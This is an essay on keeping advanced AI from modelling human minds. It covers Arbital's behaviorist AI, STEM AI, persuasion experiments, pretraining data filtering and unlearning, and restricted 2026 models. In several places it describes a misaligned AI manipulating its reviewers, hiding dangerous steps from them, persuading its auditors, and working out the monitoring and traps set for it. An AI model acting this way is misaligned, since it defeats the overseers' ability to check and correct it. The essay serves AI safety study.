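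The limit also covers other AIs, the AI's own programmers and, to some extent, the AI itself. Arbital describes this as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it able to carry out a pivotal act. Developers would still have to solve most of the other problems of a Task AGI, including getting it to accept correction.

### What the limit might prevent

An AI that needs its operators' approval can get it by improving its plan or by influencing the operators. If it knows that one reviewer skims appendices and another rarely contradicts her boss, it can put a dangerous step in an appendix and show the plan to the boss first. An AI without this knowledge could still propose a dangerous plan, but it would hide the danger only by luck.

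Detailed models of people might also suffer. To predict how a patient would react to a bad diagnosis, an AI might simulate the patient so closely that the simulation is a person and feels the distress. It might run millions of slightly different versions and delete the ones that fit the evidence badly. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Nobody knows whether a computation can be conscious, but an AI that never models a person in detail avoids this form of mind crime.

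One strange danger is that a superintelligence elsewhere in the universe could in theory take control of an AI on Earth without sending it a signal. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how. Suppose the AI wants to do what its programmers want, and has to work out from its inputs who they are. It reasons that a distant superintelligence might be running a million copies of it in simulated worlds. It can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it puts the chance that it is the original at about one in a million. It concludes that its programmers are most likely characters the superintelligence invented, and it obeys them.

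This can only happen if the AI thinks about distant superintelligences. Arbital therefore recommends that any AI short of a fully autonomous sovereign not think about them at all. Christiano, who had described the problem earlier, replied that it was "pretty futile" to stop a sophisticated AI from considering something that people can already imagine. He thought that an AI that kept wrongly predicting it was in a simulation should learn from its mistakes, perhaps after a hundred of them. But if a superintelligence really were running a million copies of the AI, nearly all of them would be right to believe they were in a simulation, so a method that removes only false beliefs wouldn't remove this one.

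The limit might also make it harder for the AI to improve itself, because an AI that can't study minds in detail will have trouble redesigning its own. Arbital claims only that self-improvement would become somewhat harder. Without understanding psychology, the AI could still get more hardware, or try random changes and keep the ones that worked, which is roughly how evolution produced human minds.

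### Two ways to build one

One way is to design an AI that detects when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and switches to an approved kind of model. In the lithium example, the AI might start by predicting deliveries, find that strikes explain the delays, and begin to predict what the union's leader will do next. It would then have to stop and go back to using the frequency of strikes.

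To avoid simulating people by accident, this AI would need what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate. *Nonperson Predicates* defines this as a test that returns 1 for anything that is a person and either 0 or 1 for anything that isn't. Only a result of 0 is conclusive, and it means that the computation is not a person. A test that always returns 1 meets the definition but would forbid every computation. Developers need a test that has no loopholes and still clears enough harmless computations for the AI to do its job.

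Arbital lists several further requirements. The AI would have to screen its subprograms and self-modifications as well as its theories about the world. It would have to recognise every attempt to model a human, including when it models things that humans partly affect, such as traffic or the price of copper. It would also need some approved models of people that are clearly not conscious, perhaps with a slightly richer model of what its programmers intend. It would have to keep all these restrictions when it modified itself. Excluding alien civilisations might be easier, because nobody has seen any and the AI could leave them out without damaging the rest of its world model.

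The other way is to build a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent, or KANSI. Its developers understand its algorithms and choose its abilities, and the AI doesn't redesign itself. Whenever the AI needs to think about a new subject, a person decides whether to allow that. The developers could then approve metallurgy and optics but never psychology.

Restricting the AI to a list of approved subjects takes a great deal of supervision, though it doesn't require a theory of consciousness. Arbital gives the example of an AI that tries to open a new subject involving human minds once every second. If each of the 86,400 daily requests takes five minutes to check, the project needs 900 people working eight-hour shifts just to check them. The AI must also never get around the list, even unintentionally, or build a second AI that has no list.

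Both designs assume that developers can see which subject the AI is thinking about, which they can't reliably do with today's language models.

### Human judgment as an independent check

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, makes the most developed case for leaving knowledge of people out of an AI. They worried that most AI safety research was moving towards systems that learn what people want by modelling their choices or approval.

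They imagine an AGI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with good arguments and supporting figures. Whether they should trust it with the real city depends partly on whether it has a model of the people judging it. If it has no such model, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good, but otherwise the design may look good because the system has learned what reviewers like.

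An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose 60% of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they might also approve 10% of the bad ones, and a design that passes review then has a 93% chance of being good. If the system has learned to appeal to them, they might approve 80% of the bad ones, and a design that passes then has a 64% chance of being good, only slightly higher than the 60% chance it had before review.

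Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher the student's mark, the less reliably it measures how well they know the subject.

Even a system with no model of people may end up with faults its reviewers can't see, if developers change it each time reviewers reject a design and repeat this over many rounds. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker because it operates only when developers revise the system, whereas a system that models its reviewers can adjust to them every time it looks for an answer.

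Knowledge of people could also make ordinary programming mistakes worse. A mistake might reverse an AI's goal, so that it minimises what it should maximise. A puzzle-solving AI would then avoid solving puzzles, while an AI with an accurate model of what people value might deliberately produce what they hate most. Other AIs or people could also try to control the second AI by threatening what it values. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, but they think developers should decide early whether a system will model people, and then either do it very well or avoid it altogether.

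Another reason to avoid modeling human minds is that it probably makes an AI much harder to monitor. If an AI is only supposed to think about physics, any sign that it is thinking about people is a warning, whereas monitors of an AI that is supposed to think about people have to tell its honest thoughts from its manipulative ones.

But some kinds of supervision teach an AI about its supervisors. The AI learns little about people who judge only whether its bridge design stands up in a simulator, but if they also judge each step of its reasoning, it learns which kinds of reasoning they like. Developers could withhold this feedback, but the AI might then learn to reason in ways that nobody can follow.

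### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, turned the idea into a machine learning proposal called STEM AI, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes and assesses. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools that examine its internal workings to check that it isn't thinking about anything else.

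Hubinger asks whether a model that pursued its training objective perfectly would be safe. A STEM AI that did so probably would not be, because the best possible problem-solver would have reasons to acquire resources and resist interference. The hope is that the real model never becomes one. Confining it to science isn't enough, since it could build another AI that models people. Hubinger suggests that developers either prevent the model from doing any internal optimisation or make it "myopic", so that it judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores later consequences. Both might be easier if the model never has to represent an agent such as a human.

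STEM AI could be useless for much of what people want from AI, but Hubinger thinks nanotechnology or cures for major diseases could be worth more than all the uses it excludes. Such advances might give the AI's owners enough of an advantage to work on aligning a more general AI.

The owners would have to do that work without STEM AI's help, because alignment research requires thinking about humans, which STEM AI must avoid to stay safe. It is the only one of the eleven proposals that can't be used for this research. Hubinger warns that its inventions could make advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. As a partial remedy, he suggests concentrating on technologies that might help with alignment, such as running human brains as software.

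This criticism matters less for a pivotal act than for a general research programme. A system that disables AI chips gives people time whether or not it can do alignment research. The criticism is, however, a serious problem for Ngo's plan, in which the pivotal act is itself a breakthrough in alignment.

The safety of STEM AI also depends on how capable it is. If it is only slightly better than people at science, its ignorance of them might prevent it from deceiving them successfully. A much more capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people, since they control the electricity and the laboratories, and it might learn very quickly.

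### Christiano's doubts

In a comment on Arbital's entry, Christiano said the behaviorist AI was too improbable to be worth thinking about until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a "massive efficacy hit" for safety, and that they would do so only if they were extremely well coordinated and every reasonable way of controlling a more capable AI had failed.

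How much usefulness an AI loses under the limit depends on the job. A company that sells chatbots would lose nearly its whole product. A project that needs a new material might lose very little, at least until it had to negotiate for a factory. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest against the idea that the AI industry would adopt the limit voluntarily, and weaker against its use by a single project that is ahead of its competitors and has one engineering task.

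He also doubted that keeping an AI from modeling human minds would make it much safer. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI but would lose control once it started thinking about people. He thought such a system would have a "super scary bug" that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

Developers shouldn't rely on an AI's ignorance of human minds to make it safe if it is badly aligned. Yudkowsky and Bensinger would presumably agree, since they want developers to over-engineer the system as well as limit it. But operators have a better chance of noticing a slightly wrong goal before the AI does something irreversible if the AI knows nothing about them. Keeping the AI ignorant of human minds is most valuable to developers who expect to miss some errors, and it adds little if they have other reliable ways to catch them.

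### Telling it what to do

An AI that doesn't model human minds may not understand people's instructions. In the discussion of Task AGIs on Arbital, Christiano doubted that an AI could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would consider harmful.

Yudkowsky's answer was again a conservative AI that keeps side effects small and lets people check the large ones. Such an AI could make a burrito, for example, without knowing whether people would welcome a future in which AIs make burritos. He acknowledged that keeping side effects small is difficult, because an AI told to minimise its impact might rearrange the whole universe to do so.

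Christiano proposed a thought experiment to show that predicting people adds little danger. He imagined changing an AI that is safe when it consults a human so that it usually guesses what the human would have said. He argued that the new AI can fail catastrophically only if it guesses wrong or if the original would have failed too. Most wrong guesses would be harmless, since the AI needs no subtle understanding to know that users don't want to die. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that a human who hasn't seen the last 99 questions, because the AI answered them itself, may respond differently to the hundredth. The AI might also find unusual proposals that a person would approve by mistake.

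If Christiano is right, developers gain little by keeping an AI ignorant of its users. In Yudkowsky's view, however, an AI that searches for whatever its users would approve is dangerous even when it predicts their approval accurately, because people sometimes approve terrible plans.

Even if its task is perfectly clear, the AI has to explain its plan to people, and a good explanation depends on what they already know. A chemist who understands her colleagues will notice if they are reading grams as milligrams, but a behaviorist AI might not. Not modeling its operators' minds keeps it from noticing when it has confused them, as well as from deliberately deceiving them.

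The AI could also learn about people from its task. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transport system is for human passengers, so the AI can hardly design one without any model of them. Even abstract puzzles contain clues about whoever wrote them. An engineering dataset might reveal the size of human hands, the temperatures people find comfortable and the mistakes that tired machine operators make. These clues are much less than the AI would need to manipulate a particular programmer, but a sufficiently capable AI might infer a lot from them.

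### What persuasion experiments show about current models

Today's leading models are close to the opposite of a behaviorist AI, because learning to predict human text rewards them for modelling people. Persuasion experiments indirectly measure how well models can use what they have learned about people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and skilled humans at persuasion. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

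The human persuaders included the best performers from an online tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In later experiments, the researchers recruited professional fundraisers and coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

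| Persuaders | Increase in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while the fundraisers raised it by about 7p, though their firm had collected money for the same charity for years.

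The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

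Earlier research suggests the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites large experiments in which factual richness made messages much more persuasive than tailoring them to the individual did. But the evidence on tailoring is mixed, and one study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

These results weaken the case for a behaviorist AI in one respect. If an AI can persuade people by giving them more claims than they can check, it may not need a detailed model of any particular person. An engineering AI that produced 400 pages of correct-looking chemistry might get a bad plan approved without understanding its reviewers. Operators could reduce this risk by limiting how much the AI writes and how fast, which is far easier than removing its knowledge of psychology. But they would then have less information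 to check the plan with.

But the slowed-down AI still did as well as coached champions. It had to choose arguments that people would find convincing and respond to their objections, which an AI that knew only physics presumably couldn't do.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading would help little if operators had already approved an irreversible plan.

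Covert persuasion was much less effective in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot during that time, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

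The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, which could easily have been chance. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Among those who did, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, as a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

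An AI working on a pivotal act would have far more opportunities to persuade people. Its operators would discuss its plan with it every day, and a misaligned AI would want to influence that plan. Long technical arguments wouldn't look suspicious, because producing them would be its job. The conditions would be closer to those in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who also mention that a misaligned AI could persuade the people who audit it.

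In both experiments, the AI was following instructions to persuade. The results show how current models can affect people's opinions, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would try to manipulate its operators on its own initiative.

### Learning without human text

Developers could try to keep an AI from modeling human minds by training it on something other than human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world is much less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself, and the rules of Go don't describe people.

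Training an AI without a human teacher works well when a computer can check the answers. A program can verify a mathematical proof or calculate whether a simulated beam will break, so an AI can practise these tasks millions of times. It is much harder to train an AI this way to design a brain scanner or a new biotechnology. A simulator includes only the physics that its programmers put in, and an AI that learns to exploit the simulator's errors will produce designs that fail in a real laboratory. Measurements from telescopes and microscopes don't have this defect, but they are expensive, and an AI doesn't learn how to plan an experiment from a list of measurements.

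People's writing also records thousands of years of practice in breaking down problems, noticing mistakes and deciding what to try next, which is hard to replace. An AI trained without this writing would have to discover general reasoning for itself, perhaps through a process as long and wasteful as evolution. If it succeeded, it might reason in a way that its developers couldn't understand. It would then know little about people, but its developers would find it harder to tell what else it knew.

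Developers could compromise by training on scientific text and removing everything about people. But information about human minds is unusually hard to remove, because it also appears in text about other subjects. A paper on catalysts reflects what its authors expected reviewers to doubt, and a lathe manual warns against mistakes its readers are likely to make.

The most practical version might keep the AI narrow and leave the general reasoning to people. Engineers would break a project into thousands of well-defined problems in physics and mathematics, and a system that knew nothing about humans would solve them. This could help design a better microscope, but the time engineers need to decide which problems to pose would limit its use for a pivotal act. A rival's general AI could choose the problems as well as solve them.

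The developers could use a language model to pose the problems faster. The language model would have the knowledge of people and the solver the knowledge of matter, so neither alone would have the combination Yudkowsky fears. But the language model would receive the solver's answers, so the developers would have to make sure the two together couldn't do what the separation was meant to prevent.

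## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Psychology is hard to keep out of a language model's training text, but researchers have had more success removing narrower subjects, mainly biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a capable model can lack knowledge of one subject and still be good at others. If Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars applied to facts as well as skills, a model that was good at ordinary biology would also be good at dangerous biology, even if its developers had removed the dangerous material from its training text.

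Most of these researchers want to stop people from misusing a model. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can train it further, so researchers measure how much further training it takes to bring the missing subject back. The developers of a minimal AI would keep its weights secret and wouldn't want to restore the subject, but the measurement would still help them, because if a subject comes back after very little training, the model may never have lost it.

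### Unlearning

Before 2025, researchers mostly tried to remove knowledge from models that already had it, an approach called unlearning. RMU, a leading method from 2024, trains a finished model so that its internal activity moves towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted subject, while trying to keep the activity unchanged on other text. Circuit breaking, also from 2024, is similar but pushes the activity on unwanted text away from its original pattern instead of towards a random one.

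Models did badly on questions about the unwanted subject after this treatment, but the effect didn't last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training or fewer could consistently undo the existing methods. (Each step adjusts the model's weights using one batch of text.) In the paper's tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of text about the subject.

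The usual explanation is that unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing most of it. That would make unlearning an unreliable way to limit a minimal AI. The developers' tests would detect no knowledge of virology, but later routine training could accidentally bring it back.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to keep models from learning the unwanted biology at all. They removed it from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

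The filter had to use little enough compute to run on a huge collection of documents. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted biology. A simple text search then approved every document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. The rest went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples to tell unwanted biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model that the data was for.

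The strictest version of the filter removed every document the search had flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total, without using the classifier. A weaker version used the classifier in the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data for comparison.

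To test them, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare them.

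The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

Filtering held up much better than circuit breaking under further training. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing biology. Even when trained directly on the unwanted subject, they resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

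Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the data each model had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small amount, and expect an attacker to have more trouble finding suitable text than paying for the computing. Slow relearning is also imperfect evidence that a model lacks knowledge of a subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that the speed of relearning depends partly on how the weights are arranged, so even complete filtering doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

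The most important result for a minimal AI is that the filtered models had lost the facts but could still read about the subject and reason from what they read. The team tested this with 1,000 questions, each about the summary of a biology paper, and the models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the team recommends combining it with filtering, although no combination worked when the models had both the summaries and further training.

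An AI working on a pivotal act would read papers, laboratory results and messages from its operators for months. If its developers had filtered virology out of its training data, they would have to keep virology out of everything it read afterwards, much as the operators of a KANSI would approve each new subject. They would also have to consider what it could learn from experiments.

The team also tried to teach some models false biology, using documents that another AI had rewritten to contain errors. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The team suspects the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

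### Weaker results from AI companies

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, with a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a "medium" model whose exact size they don't give. Filtering lowered its accuracy on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance. Its performance on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

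The other two-thirds remained. The model also had very little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model with much more.

Chen and colleagues also compared several classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on test documents, but it cost too much to run on the whole training set, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained with this two-step filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained with no filter, possibly because AI had written the test documents, which may not have resembled the real ones. So developers can't assume that the classifier with the best test score will remove the most knowledge.

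OpenAI's experience was more discouraging. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released that August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without the same reduction in biology data. OpenAI's researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but gpt-oss was about as good as its general abilities would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

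The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment. It also isn't clear how much OpenAI removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes their results hard to compare. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about such things.

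These results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues removed more text, deliberately discarding many harmless documents to catch the harmful ones. Another possible explanation is that a stronger model can use the remaining text to reconstruct what was removed. Better filters would help if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, filtering will become less useful as models approach the ability a pivotal act needs.

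### Copying a model that has unlearned

Distillation can make unlearning last. Developers first apply unlearning to a model, then distill it by training a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the old one's outputs. Any knowledge still hidden in the old model's weights doesn't show in those outputs, so the new model has little chance to learn it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tried this with languages and with arithmetic, which is closer to a skill than a body of facts. The resulting models could match ones trained only on permitted data. But the new model needed as many training steps as the old one, so a developer would pay for roughly two full training runs. The models had at most 500 million weights. O'Brien and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that it tested the models against no more than 500 steps of further training.

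### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Developers can also let a model learn the unwanted subject, but only in weights they plan to delete. An early version, *Gradient Routing* (2024), trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and confined what it learned from 20 virology-related terms, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a chosen set of those weights. The researchers then deleted that set and retrained the model on some virology. Its prediction error on the unwanted biology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

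Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of each layer's weights for biology. On biology articles, training changed only the reserved weights. On certain articles that were clearly about something else, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

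They then measured how much biology text each version of the model needed to catch up with a model that had learned biology normally.

| Method | Training steps | Biology text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology to reserved weights and deleting them | 350 | 92 million |

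The new method was as durable as the strictest filter but preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It needed about 5% to 6% more compute than normal training to reach the same general ability.

It also works well when a classifier misses some documents. In another test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model that was learning English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model retained only about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as a normal model would learn from one million. The reserved weights already specialised in Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too.

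However, their largest model had only 254 million weights, and they measured how well it predicted text, which may not reflect what it can do. They expect the model to use information in its prompt as well as a filtered model would.

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues tested their removable modules in models of up to 5 billion weights. One training run produced versions with different subjects missing. Producing the same versions by filtering would have taken five runs. When half the data was unlabelled, deleting a module removed its subject much more completely than filtering did.

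One of their results shows that removing a topic can make little difference. They trained a small model on children's stories with certain topics removed. On one missing topic, the model still did as well as a normal model 61% of the way through its training, and filtering gave almost the same result. Most of what a model needs to write a story about a deadline is also useful for other stories. Their cybersecurity results also call for caution, because they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, and a model could do that badly but still break into a computer.

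### Filtering single tokens

A dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise harmless document, and a model can learn from such scattered text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

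A classifier identified the medical tokens in each document. In one version, these tokens stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead raised that fraction to about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They were slightly worse than unfiltered models at biology and about as good at other subjects. Restoring their medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

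The models could still detect that medical questions were unfamiliar. After refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. This is encouraging for a behaviorist AI, which has to detect when a problem has become about minds. But the models were bad at distinguishing between medical subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease, so developers couldn't easily permit one and forbid the other.

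The main weakness is the labels. Adding random mistakes to fairly accurate labels made the filter much less effective, even when the increase in errors was small. Removing more text could compensate, but it made the models worse at everything. The classifier also looks for text *about* medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine.

A newer method, *DETER* (2026), suppresses the subject throughout training and was harder to undo than token filtering. Undoing DETER took more than five times as much compute for the largest model as for the smallest.

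### Larger models

Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found that filtering works better in larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report the same for models trained on protein sequences instead of text, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Larger models lost more ability on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. When they removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly stayed good at the others. This suggests that a model's knowledge of different subjects can be surprisingly separate.

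But these comparisons are between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. Developers of a minimal AI need to know whether the filtered model can do something dangerous. A larger filtered model can know more than a smaller one even if it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations, scoring how closely the models' rankings agreed with laboratory results, with 1 as perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, even though the filtered models had not trained on any viral proteins.

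A rough calculation for medicine shows the same problem. Suppose someone trained a model with as much compute as GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and token filtering still slowed its learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000. It would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is probably several times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest unfiltered model, which did better than chance on medical exams. The factor rose with model size in their experiments, so the filtered model would probably know less medicine than this estimate implies, but there is no reason to expect it to know none.

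Restoring the lost ability was also cheap. The cost rose with the size of the protein model, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the largest needed less than $80 of computing.

Experiments on much larger models are rare because each requires a new training run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on training data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Training each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. This is about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which is far too weak for a pivotal act.

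### Skills are harder to remove than facts

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that only a few documents contain. A model that never reads about a particular experiment is unlikely to guess its result. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why their filtering succeeded while attempts to filter out toxic language had mixed results. Models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. A model can be rude without knowing any special facts, since rudeness takes only ordinary words and a tendency to use them offensively.

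Image generators have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models still produced unsafe images even when their training data contained no images that the filter had flagged. Further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe images, in one case from 16.6% to 25.3%. The models had presumably learned to combine things that were harmless separately.

The abilities that Yudkowsky most wants to leave out are more like rudeness than virology, in that they aren't learned from a small set of documents. An AI can manipulate its operators with true statements about chemistry, and it can look for ways around an obstacle using the same reasoning it uses to debug a program. Cybersecurity is in between, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists attacking and defending computers as skills that may be too intertwined for filtering to separate.

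So the experiments show that the comparison with red and blue cars applies poorly to facts, but they don't refute it, because it is about skills.

### Working out what is missing

A strong enough reasoner might rediscover facts its developers removed from its training data. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by removing a discovery from a model's training data and giving the model time to find it again. The closest evidence is from the protein models, which regained part of their lost ability after further training on permitted data alone. An AI system that can settle open mathematical conjectures could presumably also find a proof deleted from its training data.

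A reader of a post by Roland and colleagues asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could work it out for themselves. The reply was that it would, because the model would have to use more compute to do so, and the developer could watch for the dangerous material and step in. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length, which gives monitors much more to notice. They also worry that filtering could stop improving with scale, because very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that get past the filter.

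The extra work is a real obstacle to a person who wants quick help with a weapon, but a much smaller one to an AI that spends months on a pivotal act with a lot of compute. Monitoring might still catch the attempt if the AI writes down its reasoning and its monitors can follow it, since virology would stand out in a project about batteries.

Facts also differ in how easily an AI could work them out. It can derive a theorem by thinking, but it would need a laboratory to learn how an unfamiliar microbe behaves, and it could not deduce which operator checks the logs on Sundays. Arbitrary facts like the last are the best candidates for removal. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about the traps and monitoring that developers use to catch it. An AI without this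 knowledge would have to learn about the monitoring while under it.

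## Claude Mythos 5.2: a science model held back in AI research

AI research is harder to leave out of a model than virology because it consists mostly of skills, such as programming and designing experiments, and filtering training data works best on facts. But a developer following the minimality principle would especially want to leave out AI research, because an AI that can improve AI could help build a stronger successor without the same limits. Yudkowsky's proposed KANSI, for instance, is an AI that never redesigns itself.

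In 2026, Anthropic released two generations of models with restrictions on this kind of work. The June model kept all its abilities, but Anthropic restricted what most users could get from it. In the November models, Anthropic reportedly held back two of the abilities, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, have the same weights. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes new classifiers that check Fable 5's conversations for certain subjects, including work that would speed up frontier AI development.

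Anthropic meant the category to be narrow. Its examples are software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model), systems that spread a training run over many machines, and the design of AI chips. It expected the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research. Fable 5 would presumably give full help to a student adapting a small model to medical notes, but not to an engineer coordinating ten thousand chips.

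At first, the safeguard worked without telling users. They protested, and two days after the release Anthropic made it visible. When the classifier is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a stated reason by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

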